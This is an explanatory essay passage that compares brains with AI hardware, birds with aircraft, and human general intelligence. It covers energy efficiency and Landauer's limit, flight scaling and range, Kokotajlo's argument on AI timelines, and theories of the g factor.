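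The difference is clearer for learning. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, say that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems for a lifetime of learning. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts. A 100-day run at 100 megawatts uses as much energy as 45,000 brains do in 30 years. However, a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours to answer a typical text prompt. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds, which is less time than a person would need to write many of those answers.

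Brains also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, several hundred thousand times fewer. The comparison is not quite fair, since the child can also see, touch and ask questions, while the models learn 119 languages and far more facts. Machines can sometimes make up for scarce data with extra computation. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero reached about human level on a set of Atari video games after playing each for two hours, but it simulated many more moves than it played.

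### Is the brain already as efficient as possible?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that engineers will find it hard to improve much on the brain's efficiency. He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same size, data and power supply, which he puts at 10 watts, half the usual estimate. His main interest was how quickly AI might improve. If brains wasted most of their energy, the first machines to match them could soon become far more efficient, but if brains are near the limit, hardware progress should be slower.

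Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, and thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder elsewhere. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, each one uses about seven million times the minimum for a single bit. Yudkowsky's estimate is similar, at about a million times the limit.

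Cannell replies that a synapse does much more than erase one bit, and that it performs something like an 8-bit multiplication. Synapses represent numbers by the amount of charge that flows, and random noise makes that amount imprecise, so such a multiplication would take about 100,000 charged particles. By one estimate based on his figures, this would need about 300,000 times Landauer's minimum energy, which would leave the brain only about 20 times above the practical limit. Cannell adds that reliable bits need more energy than the minimum, and that a wire must use energy for every nanometre a bit travels.

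*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from 2023, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to moving it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A device can in principle recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable. Nothing in physics requires a computer to multiply by letting charge flow through a synapse. By the reply's calculation, the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is thousands of times lower than Cannell's figure.

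Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Proposed reversible computers would avoid most of this loss, but Cannell doubts they will be practical soon.

A prize contest that year produced a more concrete objection. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a calculation that a 100-metre coaxial cable could in theory lose only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10. This shows that the bound is not a law of physics, though it doesn't show that chips could do as well, because the cable is far too thick to use inside one. The organiser, who had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view, became much more sceptical but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

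Two physicists had given similar opinions to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before Cannell wrote. David Wolpert expected axons to be very far from the theoretical limit, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send a single bit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

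The critics are right about the laws of physics, but Cannell may still be right that ordinary chips will struggle to beat the brain's performance per watt, partly because they use so much energy moving data. He calculates that a graphics chip would need about 3,000 joules to read the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from its memory once, or 300 kilowatts to do so 100 times a second. A brain avoids this because each synapse both stores its strength and uses it. Machines can use less energy per copy by running many copies of a network together and reading the strengths once for all of them.

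### Efficiency is not capability

Machines could be more capable than people even if Cannell is right about efficiency. His limit is on what a system can do with a brain's power supply, and a machine can use more power. Birds use little energy per mile, but an airliner crosses the Atlantic much faster. Landauer's limit also leaves room for more capable machines. It sets a minimum amount of heat for each erased bit, but it doesn't limit how many bits a machine can erase with enough power and cooling, or how well it uses them. A better method can solve the same problem with far fewer operations.

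By Cannell's own estimate, a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand human-like agents at about a kilowatt each, if researchers knew how to train them. Each agent would use 50 times as much power as a 20-watt brain, but its electricity and cooling would cost only about $2,000 a year. A one-gigawatt site could run a million agents.

Extra power could also make a machine think faster. Cannell thinks brains are slow because running faster would take too much energy. He estimates that a machine with the brain's design and efficiency would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times as fast. No animal could supply that much power to its brain, but an electric shower uses about that much. Nobody has built such a machine, and keeping it cool would be difficult. Cannell expects artificial minds to have "numerous transformative advantages over humans", including speed and the ability to copy themselves.

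Efficiency matters more where power is scarce. A walking robot has to carry its battery, so a brain that needed a kilowatt would be a serious burden. The robot could reduce this burden by sending harder problems to a data centre, as long as it could wait for the answers.

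## Birds, aircraft and what the comparison shows

The last step of the argument is the precedent of flight. No bird can fly as fast as a jet or carry as much. But birds still do several things better than aircraft, so which is better depends on the measure.

| Measure | Birds | Aircraft | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | 111.5 km/h (common swift) | 3,530 km/h (SR-71 Blackbird) | Aircraft |
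| Height | about 11 km (Rüppell's vulture) | over 23 km (Zephyr) | Aircraft |
| Payload | a few kilograms (large eagles) | about 120 tonnes (Boeing 747 freighter) | Aircraft |
| Longest non-stop flight | 13,560 km (bar-tailed godwit) | 41,467 km (GlobalFlyer) | Aircraft |
| Mass × distance per joule | 1.4–3.0 kg·m (wandering albatross) | 0.39–0.83 kg·m (Boeing 747-400) | Birds |
| Manoeuvring | can turn and brake among branches | mostly need open air | Birds |
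| Landing | on a branch, a cliff or water | usually on a runway | Birds |
| Self-repair | heal, and regrow feathers | need mechanics | Birds |
| Reproduction | lay eggs | need factories | Birds |

The Blackbird, an American spy plane, set its speed record in 1976, and rocket planes have gone faster. Peregrine falcons can exceed 320 kilometres per hour, but only in a dive. Relative to its size, though, the swift is faster than the Blackbird, covering about 180 times its own length per second compared with about 30 for the plane.

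The figures for height are less certain. We know how high the vulture flew only because it hit an airliner over West Africa in 1973. Sampson (2021), in *Airbus Zephyr breaks more aviation records during flight testing*, reported the Zephyr's height as a record for its type, a very light solar-powered aircraft with no pilot on board, but other types have flown higher.

A godwit, a wading bird, flew from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days in October 2022 without stopping for food or rest, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. In 2006 the adventurer Steve Fossett flew farther than the godwit in GlobalFlyer, a fragile aircraft that carried little except fuel. Ordinary airliners beat the godwit's distance by a smaller margin. An Airbus A350-1000ULR flew 23,155 kilometres in 24 hours and 24 minutes, according to the Greek news site Madata.GR's *Νέο παγκόσμιο ρεκόρ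 πτήσης 24 ωρών από Airbus A350-1000ULR* (2026).

Whether birds or aircraft can stay in the air longer depends on whether the birds can eat during the flight. AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* reports that a Zephyr stayed up for 67 days in 2025, while the godwit flew for 11 days without eating. But the Zephyr recharges its batteries from the sun, so it seems fair to include birds that feed in flight. Some common swifts stay in the air for about ten months, catching insects as they go. Birds are also better at landing. Aerospace America reports that AALTO, which makes the Zephyr, had to ditch the record-breaking aircraft in the Indian Ocean.

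Birds have other large advantages that are harder to quantify. A barn swallow can reportedly roll at 5,000 degrees per second, about seven times as fast as an agile military jet, although small drones have narrowed the gap. Birds also replace worn flight feathers by moulting, while no aircraft can regrow its own parts. Moulting can be slow, and *Allometry of the Duration of Flight Feather Molt in Birds* reports that a California condor needs two to three years to replace all its main flight feathers. Birds can also develop quickly. The record-breaking godwit was only four months old, according to USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record*, and airlines usually wait longer than that for a new plane.

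### Who uses less energy?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines, hoping to learn what to expect from engineered minds. The results come from its *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). The ranges reflect optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
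|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang (wartime fighter) | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Vickers Vimy (early bomber) | 0.081–0.25 | 0.025–0.05 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
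| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Paramotor (paraglider with a propeller) | 0.058–0.10 | 0.36 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

The albatross is about two to eight times as energy-efficient as the 747, the best of the machines, when efficiency takes into account both the mass moved and the distance flown. When only distance counts, the monarch butterfly is 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the model aeroplane, which crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. *Flights of wonder*, AI Impacts' announcement of the study, sums up the result as "Evolution mostly won" and estimates that a monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

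The monarch's large lead in distance per unit of energy comes mainly from its small size. It weighs about 0.6 grams, so it needs very little energy to fly, but it also carries almost nothing. In mass times distance per unit of energy, even the highest estimate for the monarch is below the lowest for the 747. How much progress engineers have made also depends on the measure. Between the Wright Flyer of 1903 and the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, mass times distance per unit of energy rose by a factor of about 15. Distance per unit of energy fell by a factor of about 60, because a 747 is so much heavier.

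The albatross's lead comes from a calculation by Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, that divided the bird's average ground speed of 12 metres per second by the 50 watts its body uses in flight. That gives 240 metres per kilojoule, which Fernandez multiplied by a body mass of 5.9 to 12.7 kilograms. The calculation counts the energy in the albatross's food but not the energy it takes from the wind, which matters a great deal. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* found that five species of albatross flapped 89–93% less when they soared using both wind and waves.

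A rough calculation suggests that the wind accounts for most of the lead. The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight a flyer holds up divided by the force it needs to keep moving forward. *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay that Life Itself has copied online, gives a ratio of about 20 for an albatross and 18 for an early 747. If an albatross's muscles turn a fifth of its food energy into useful work, a common assumption for birds, it should manage only about 0.4 kg·m/J in still air, about the same as the lower estimate for the 747.

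Machines can use free energy too. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives the solar-powered aircraft a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, at least 37 times the albatross's. But the calculation counts only one battery charge for a flight of 56,000 kilometres. It also gives the flight's length as 26 days, which was the previous record, while the US Army statement it quotes gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the battery emptied and refilled once a day, the score would fall to about 1.8, which is within the albatross's range. Even this lower score doesn't count the sunlight that ran the motors directly during the day.

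Gliding in still air allows a fairer comparison, because neither the bird nor the drone gains energy from moving air. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, reviewed published measurements for birds and for drones of similar size. They had expected a clear difference but found no definitive evidence that any species was more or less efficient than a comparable drone, partly because different ways of measuring a bird's efficiency give different results.

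AI Impacts calls its study weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineers could do. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the cases informally, picking several planes for reasons they say "are now obscure". None of the animals or machines was optimized for energy efficiency alone. An albatross has to catch fish and raise chicks, and the Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person across the English Channel.

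The researchers also noticed that all the scores for mass times distance fall within two orders of magnitude, while those for distance alone span more than eight. They take this as some evidence of a natural range of performance that would be hard to exceed by much. MacKay's chapter supports this for aircraft. He estimates that two of the most promising changes to a plane's shape and wings would improve its efficiency by only about 9% and 7.5%.

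### Why aircraft can be so much bigger than birds

The largest living birds that fly weigh less than 20 kilograms, and a loaded 747 weighs 363 tonnes. Pennycuick (1968), in *Power Requirements for Horizontal Flight in the Pigeon Columba livia*, explained why birds cannot grow that large. As a bird gets heavier, the power it needs to fly rises faster than the power its muscles can supply. For birds of the same shape and of length *l*, the argument goes as follows:

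- Weight grows as *l*³ but wing area only as *l*², so each square metre of wing has to support a weight that grows as *l*.
- A more heavily loaded wing has to move through the air faster. The necessary speed grows as the square root of the load, or *l*^(1/2).
- The force needed to overcome drag grows in proportion to weight, as *l*³. Power is force times speed, so the power needed grows as *l*^(7/2), which is the same as mass^(7/6).
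- Flight muscle makes up about 17% of most birds' weight, whatever their size, and the work it does in one wingbeat grows as *l*³. But larger wings have to beat more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/*l*. The power available therefore grows only as *l*², or mass^(2/3).

The ratio of available power to necessary power is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of mass. A bird four times as heavy as another needs about 5 times as much power but has only about 2.5 times as much, so the ratio halves. If a 3-kilogram bird has twice the power it needs, a 12-kilogram bird of the same shape has exactly enough. According to Hedenström's *Mechanics of Bird Flight*, Pennycuick's scaling suggests an upper limit of about 12 kilograms for vertebrates that fly under their own power.

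That number is only approximate. Cobb (2014) gives 16 kilograms for the great bustard. Pennycuick's own measurements would put the limit much lower. His pigeons weighed about 0.4 kilograms and could briefly produce 2.3 times the minimum power for level flight, so an enlarged pigeon should run out of spare power at about 2 kilograms. Swans weigh several times that and fly well, because they are not simply enlarged pigeons. The theory predicts how spare power shrinks with size better than it predicts the weight at which none is left.

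Soaring birds can be heavier. For *Scaling of Soaring Seabirds and Implications for Flight Abilities of Giant Pterosaurs* (2009), Sato, Sakamoto and colleagues attached motion sensors to 26 albatrosses, petrels and shearwaters. The birds flapped faster when taking off than when cruising, but the difference was smaller in larger species. By extending these trends, the researchers estimated that the two rates would meet at a body mass of 41 kilograms, with a plausible range of 26 to 75. An albatross heavier than that could not flap fast enough to stay up in a poor wind. The largest living albatrosses weigh about 12 kilograms, which may leave them a margin of safety.

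According to *Air speeds of migrating birds observed by ornithodolite*, even heavier birds are possible, but they cannot maintain altitude by flapping. The extinct *Argentavis* weighed about 70 kilograms and had a wingspan of 7 metres. So the weight of the heaviest flying bird alive today is not the limit for birds or for flight in general.

A bird enlarged to the weight of a 747 would have less than a hundredth of the power it needed. The 747 can fly because it has engines instead of muscles. Jet engines don't have to slow down as the wings get longer, as flapping muscles do, and engineers can fit more or larger engines to a heavier plane. The power needed per kilogram still rises with size, but slowly enough that, on Pennycuick's scaling, an aircraft as heavy as a 747 needs only about six times as much per kilogram as a 12-kilogram bird.

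Because a heavy aircraft has to fly faster, it can't land on a branch, so people built runways. Large birds have a milder version of the same problem. Wandering albatrosses, for example, usually have to run along the ground or the sea surface to take off.

### A limit that aircraft share with birds

Large aircraft do not automatically fly further than small birds, and MacKay explains why in his chapter. A plane stays up by pushing air down. At low speed it meets less air each second, so it must push that air down harder, which takes more energy per kilometre. At high speed ordinary drag is greater. The total drag force is smallest at the speed where the two effects are equal, and there it equals the flyer's weight, *mg*, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, *L/D*.

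The energy available is the fuel's energy per kilogram, *C*, times the mass of the fuel, which is some fraction *f* of the total mass *m*. If the engine or muscle turns a fraction *ε* of this energy into useful work, then

range = energy ÷ force = (*ε* × *C* × *f* × *m*) ÷ (*mg* ÷ *L/D*) = *ε* × *f* × (*L/D*) × (*C/g*).

The mass cancels out. The last term, *C/g*, is about 4,000 kilometres for jet fuel and about the same for fat, which has similar energy per kilogram. Any bird or plane with an efficiency of one third, a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and nearly half its total mass as fuel has a range of about 13,000 kilometres.

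The formula is simple, but it predicts the flights of the godwit and the 747 well. The godwit flew 13,560 kilometres and probably lost at least half its body weight on the way, according to UPI (2023). A 747 flew 16,560 kilometres in 1989. The formula does less well for GlobalFlyer, which was 83% fuel at take-off. It predicts about 22,000 kilometres, roughly half the true distance, mainly because it ignores how much lighter the plane became as it burned fuel. The plane also made careful use of the jet stream.

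Pennycuick had reached the same conclusion about size in 1968, noting that a hummingbird's 500-mile flight across the Gulf of Mexico is no harder in principle than it would be for a larger bird. In practice, small birds fly more slowly, so wind affects them more. A headwind of 10 miles per hour would double the hummingbird's journey time.

Replacing muscles with engines removed the limit on birds' size, which came from muscles and flapping wings, but not the limit on their range, which comes mostly from gravity, the shape of the flyer and the energy in its fuel. To exceed the limit on range by much, engineers had to build a plane that was almost all fuel or one that could gather energy on the way.

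### Biology's record is not a physical limit

The simplest lesson people draw from aircraft is that the best thing evolution has produced need not be the best possible. Animals have been flying for more than 300 million years, and none has come close to the speed of a jet in level flight. One counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that if something much better were possible, evolution would have found it.

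The comparison with flight is not enough to show that much better minds are possible, because evolution may have come close to the limit for intelligence. Ruling that out requires studying brains directly to see whether their limits are more like muscle power, which engineers could replace, or more like gravity, which they could not. The brain's slow axons and 20-watt energy supply look like the first kind of limit. That conclusion comes from studying brains and computers, and the comparison with aircraft adds little to it.

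Aircraft outperform birds most in speed and payload, and no bird would have gained much from flying at 3,500 kilometres per hour or lifting 120 tonnes. Saving energy did matter to migrating birds, and their energy efficiency is close to that of aircraft after correcting for wind. If minds follow the same pattern, machines should have their largest lead over humans at tasks that hardly affected our ancestors' reproduction.

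### Machines need not copy nature

Leonardo da Vinci tried to design machines that flapped like birds, and so did many later inventors, some of whom died testing them. According to Hedenström, the key to success was to separate the two jobs of a bird's wing, using a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust.

Kevin Kelly doubts that anything could be generally smarter than humans. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he describes a propeller attached to a fixed wing as "alien flying", a kind of flight with no precedent in biology, and expects engineers to invent equally alien kinds of thinking. He concludes that such minds will be different from ours but not above them. Aircraft do not support this contrast very well, since they are both different from birds and much faster.

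The comparison with flight makes it less worrying that computers are so unlike brains. But it doesn't show that every unfamiliar design will work, since inventors also tried many strange machines that never left the ground.

### Builders need not understand everything

Engineers built successful aircraft long before anyone fully understood how animals fly. In 1934 the French entomologist Antoine Magnan raised the puzzle that, by the known laws of physics, bumblebees should not be able to fly. According to *Advancing flight physics through natural adaptation and animal learning* (2024), Charles Ellington and colleagues resolved it in 1996 by showing that a stable spiral of air along the front edge of an insect's wing produces most of the lift. The Wright Flyer had first flown 93 years earlier. Hedenström adds that scientists still cannot exactly solve the equations for the airflow around a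 bird's flapping wings.

The Wright brothers understood a good deal about flight. Scientists had worked out the basics of lift in the 19th century, and the brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They did not need a full account of how birds fly. By analogy, an engineer might build a very capable mind without knowing how the brain works, but would probably still need some theory of learning and a way to test whether a design was improving.

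In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, developed this point into an argument about when advanced AI might arrive. He imagines two people in the late 1800s. Shorty expects flying machines soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo then has them repeat the same argument for AI. Shorty expects human-level AI soon after engineers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, and Longs again points to what nobody understands.

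Shorty was right about flight. Kokotajlo first guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the important factor, then had an assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio rose over the decades, and the first powered flights came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the data were incomplete. Most of the steam engine figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the muscle figure comes from one species of bird.

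Flight required more than engine power. In 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley twice tried to launch a piloted aircraft whose engine had about four times the power of the Wrights' at a similar weight, and it fell into the Potomac both times. The second failure came nine days before the Wrights flew. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. It also means that Shorty's "key variable" indicated when flight was becoming feasible, not how to achieve it.

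The essay's main argument, which does not depend on the engine data, is a reply to people who often say that advanced AI must be far off because brains have some important property that machines lack and nobody knows how to reproduce. Kokotajlo argues that brains would have such properties even if a much simpler design could do the same job with ten times as many neurons. Because large brains and long childhoods are such a burden to animals, evolution would have favored intricate ways of saving neurons and learning time, whether or not an engineer would need them.

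A critic therefore has to show that the missing property is both necessary and hard to achieve. Useful aircraft did not need birds' energy efficiency, and controlling a plane in the air turned out to be easier than sceptics might have expected. Kokotajlo's own test case is learning from little data. He sketches a fairly good argument that AI would need to match humans at this before it could transform the world, and that matching them would take decades, but he does not accept it. Since then, language models have become very useful in programming and mathematics while still learning from vastly more text than any person reads. For those tasks, at least, learning from as little data as a human does has not proved necessary.

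Kokotajlo goes too far in saying that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that advanced AI will be difficult. We know simple designs were enough for flight only because someone built them. Before that, the complexity of birds was a reason for some doubt. How much doubt was reasonable depends on how often complicated living things turn out to have simple substitutes. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent of flight weak evidence about timing and asks for a wider study of cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had.

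### Kilometres, kilograms and minds

We can measure a godwit's flight and an Airbus's in kilometres and easily tell which flew further. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a critic may say that "smarter than a human" lacks the clear meaning of "faster than a bird".

This objection is partly right, but it makes flight seem easier to measure than it is. Speed and range can be measured exactly, but whether a bird or an aircraft is better at flying depends on how much speed matters compared with landing on a branch, which is not a question of physics. Many mental tasks also have clear results, such as winning a game of chess or finding a correct proof. The precedent of flight can therefore be useful for one task at a time, even if there is no overall measure of either flight or intelligence.

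### Aircraft are specialists

No aircraft can do everything a bird does. A 747 cannot catch a fish, hide from a hawk or make a copy of itself. Even a mechanical dragonfly that flew perfectly would not replace real dragonflies unless it could also feed and reproduce.

A parody that appeared online in 2022 uses the comparison between birds and aircraft to joke about AI sceptics. The narrator is bored by planes and says that none has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can. The narrator calls planes merely "specialized" and birds the only truly general flyers, and concludes that most bird jobs, such as carrying messages, are safe for the foreseeable future. Birds who are still worried are advised to invest in their children's education.

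The joke works because aircraft transformed war and travel without matching birds at most of what birds do, and because carrier pigeons did go out of use. It's a good reply to anyone who dismisses a machine because it fails at something easy. But it doesn't answer the serious objection that, more than a century after the Wright Flyer, engineers have outperformed birds only with a collection of different machines, each good at a few things. No single machine is better than birds at everything, and on this evidence we might expect the same of artificial minds.

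Aircraft are a fair precedent for machines with a few decisive strengths, but not for one mind that surpasses people at every task. Carlsmith's version of the argument for catastrophic risk does not require such a mind. Specialisation may also constrain software less than it constrains aircraft, because a computer can switch programs in a fraction of a second, while a jet cannot rebuild its wings in flight.

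### Is flight a typical case?

People who cite flight chose it knowing how it turned out. They could have found such an example even if engineers had outdone nature in only one field out of twenty. The success of aircraft is therefore weak evidence of how often engineers outdo nature, and we would need to know that to predict whether they will do so with intelligence.

Nobody seems to have made a proper count. AI Impacts set out to compare evolved and engineered solutions to a range of problems, but says the project is in progress and has no results. The section of its wiki for these comparisons contains only pages about flight.

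Machines outperform living things at some tasks and fall short at others. Cranes lift far more than elephants, telescopes see much further than eagles, and ordinary solar panels capture a larger share of the energy in sunlight than crops do. But no machine heals a wound in its own surface as well as skin does, and no robot the size of an ant can look after itself as an ant can. Some cases are mixed. Soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while factories need about 450°C and very high pressure, but the factories make enough to grow food for billions of people.

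Machines tend to do better than living things at jobs that reward size, power or materials that living things can't make, and worse at jobs that need a vast number of tiny parts that assemble and maintain themselves. The brain is an extreme example of such self-assembly, but thinking also seems to benefit from speed, memory and energy, which machines have in abundance. Chip factories already make tens of billions of working transistors at a time, so the need for intricate parts is less of an obstacle to building a thinking machine than to building an artificial ant. This makes thinking a more promising case for machines than most of what living things do, but the reasons come from the properties of computers, not from the comparison with flight.

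### How much better, and how soon?

Even if thinking resembles flying in every way that matters, the comparison does not show how far machines could surpass people. Aircraft beat birds by a factor of about 30 in level speed and tens of thousands in payload, but only about three in range without refuelling, and the two are roughly equal in gliding efficiency. People can therefore cite flight to predict either vastly superior artificial minds or slightly better ones, depending on whether they choose payload or range, and the record of flight doesn't show which is the better guide.

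The comparison with flight is no more helpful for predicting dates. Leonardo drew flapping machines in the late 15th century, and about 400 years passed before anyone flew a powered aeroplane. The first 747 flew 66 years after that. Kokotajlo's engine data might have helped someone in 1890 to guess that powered flight was near, but only if they had already picked the right variable. For AI, people still disagree about what that variable is and what value it has to reach.

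## Is intelligence a single quantity?

The argument from evolution assumes that natural selection could raise or lower intelligence, much as it can body weight. This assumption combines three claims: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a single underlying cause explains this, and natural selection acted on that cause. Each claim could be true without the next. A century of testing supports the correlation, but psychologists still dispute the single cause, and there is little direct evidence about selection.

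### The general factor in humans

Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of adults and finds the following correlations. The numbers are invented. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly.

| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
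| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A single hidden factor can account for the whole table. Each test's correlation with this factor is called its loading, and the loadings here are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for rotation and 0.5 for digit memory. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. For vocabulary and puzzles, that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, and the four squares average about 44%.

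The general factor, or g, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), and 40–60% according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, and from factors specific to each test. A person's g also predicts school results and job performance better than any specific ability does, so it is not just a product of test design.

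However, g describes differences between people and leaves out what they have in common. Nearly everyone learns to speak, so the capacity for grammar hardly affects g, no matter how much human thinking depends on grammar. For the same reason, g in humans can't show what separates humans from chimpanzees.

### How a factor can appear without a single cause

Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor (g) in 1904, attributed it to a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed more concrete causes, such as the speed of mental processing, working memory or brain size. All of these correlate with g, but psychologists have not accepted any of them as its sole cause.

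In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests is enough to produce a general factor, g. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests share about 25 processes, and their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though no process is used in every test. Thomson's theory does not easily explain why some very narrow tests, which presumably draw on few processes, are closely related to g, or why brain damage sometimes destroys one ability but spares the rest.

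In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version called process overlap theory. In their account, the processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, contribute to many kinds of test, while verbal and spatial processes contribute only to their own kinds. A person needs both to solve a problem, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Someone with a 50% chance of meeting a question's demands on attention and a 90% chance of meeting its verbal demands has a 45% chance of answering correctly. Perfect verbal ability would raise that only to 50%. Kovacs and Conway explain in *What Is IQ?* that, on this theory, the correlations do not require any general intelligence. An IQ score is then more like a price index, which summarises many prices but does not cause them to rise.

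Conway and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom had 200 uncorrelated processes. The simulated scores on nine tests fitted a standard model of intelligence with g at the top. In the simulation, three separate attention skills each helped to predict g, but in three sets of data from real people, only one did. Conway and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to how earlier researchers measured attention. They may be right, but the theory's most distinctive prediction remains unconfirmed.

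Abilities might also become correlated because they help one another to develop. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with clearer water also had more plants and more fish, a factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but the correlations could arise because the water, plants and fish support one another.

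In their mathematical model, each ability starts near zero and grows towards a limit of its own, which depends on the brain tissue behind it. The other abilities raise the level it finally reaches. When growth stops,

ability = its own limit + M × (the sum of all the other abilities),

where M is the strength of the help. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, chose every limit independently, and set M to 0.05. The finished abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well, although the model contains no general ability.

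This follows from the formula, in which raising one limit by 1 unit raises that ability by about 1.14 units and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. Somebody who is lucky in one respect is therefore slightly better at everything else. Two people can also have the same g for different reasons, one because of an exceptional memory and the other because of a gift for language.

The result depends on abilities helping one another fairly strongly. With M at 0.02, the same formula gives a correlation of only about 0.07, and with M above 1/15 the abilities would grow forever. But the model explains why a child's test scores in the first three years of life barely predict the same person's scores at 18, a fact that is awkward for the idea of a single fixed cause. If g forms gradually as abilities help one another, early scores should be poor predictors.

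Test scores from one moment often can't show whether abilities share one common cause or strengthen each other, because some versions of the mutual-help model imply exactly the same correlations as a common-cause model. Training experiments offer other evidence. If g came from one trainable ability, such as working memory, practising that ability should improve unrelated ones. In a commentary published with the review by Burkart and colleagues, Ruben Arslan and colleagues cite an assessment that existing studies cannot establish such an effect. That counts against a trainable common cause, but not against one that practice can't change, such as the speed of nerve signals.

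Genes could also cause abilities to correlate. In another commentary, Franck Ramus points out that most genes active in the brain influence several of its functions, and that each function contributes to several abilities. Harmful mutations would therefore tend to worsen many abilities at once, so a general factor could appear even in a mind made entirely of separate parts.

### General intelligence in other animals

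Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals by comparing individuals within a species and by comparing different species. The best evidence within a species comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks, including finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and remembering danger. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation in several of these experiments.

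The 38% found in mice indicates a weaker factor than a similar percentage in humans, because the same percentage means less when there are fewer tests. The usual method finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation. With five unrelated tests, this combination would capture 20% in a very large sample, and nearly 30% by chance in a sample of 50 mice. A figure of 38% implies an average correlation of only about 0.2 between tasks, half the average in the human example above. The mouse result is still convincing because researchers have repeated it many times, once with 241 animals. Fearfulness, eyesight and strength don't seem to explain it, and mice with a higher g are also better at working out the meaning of a new item by elimination.

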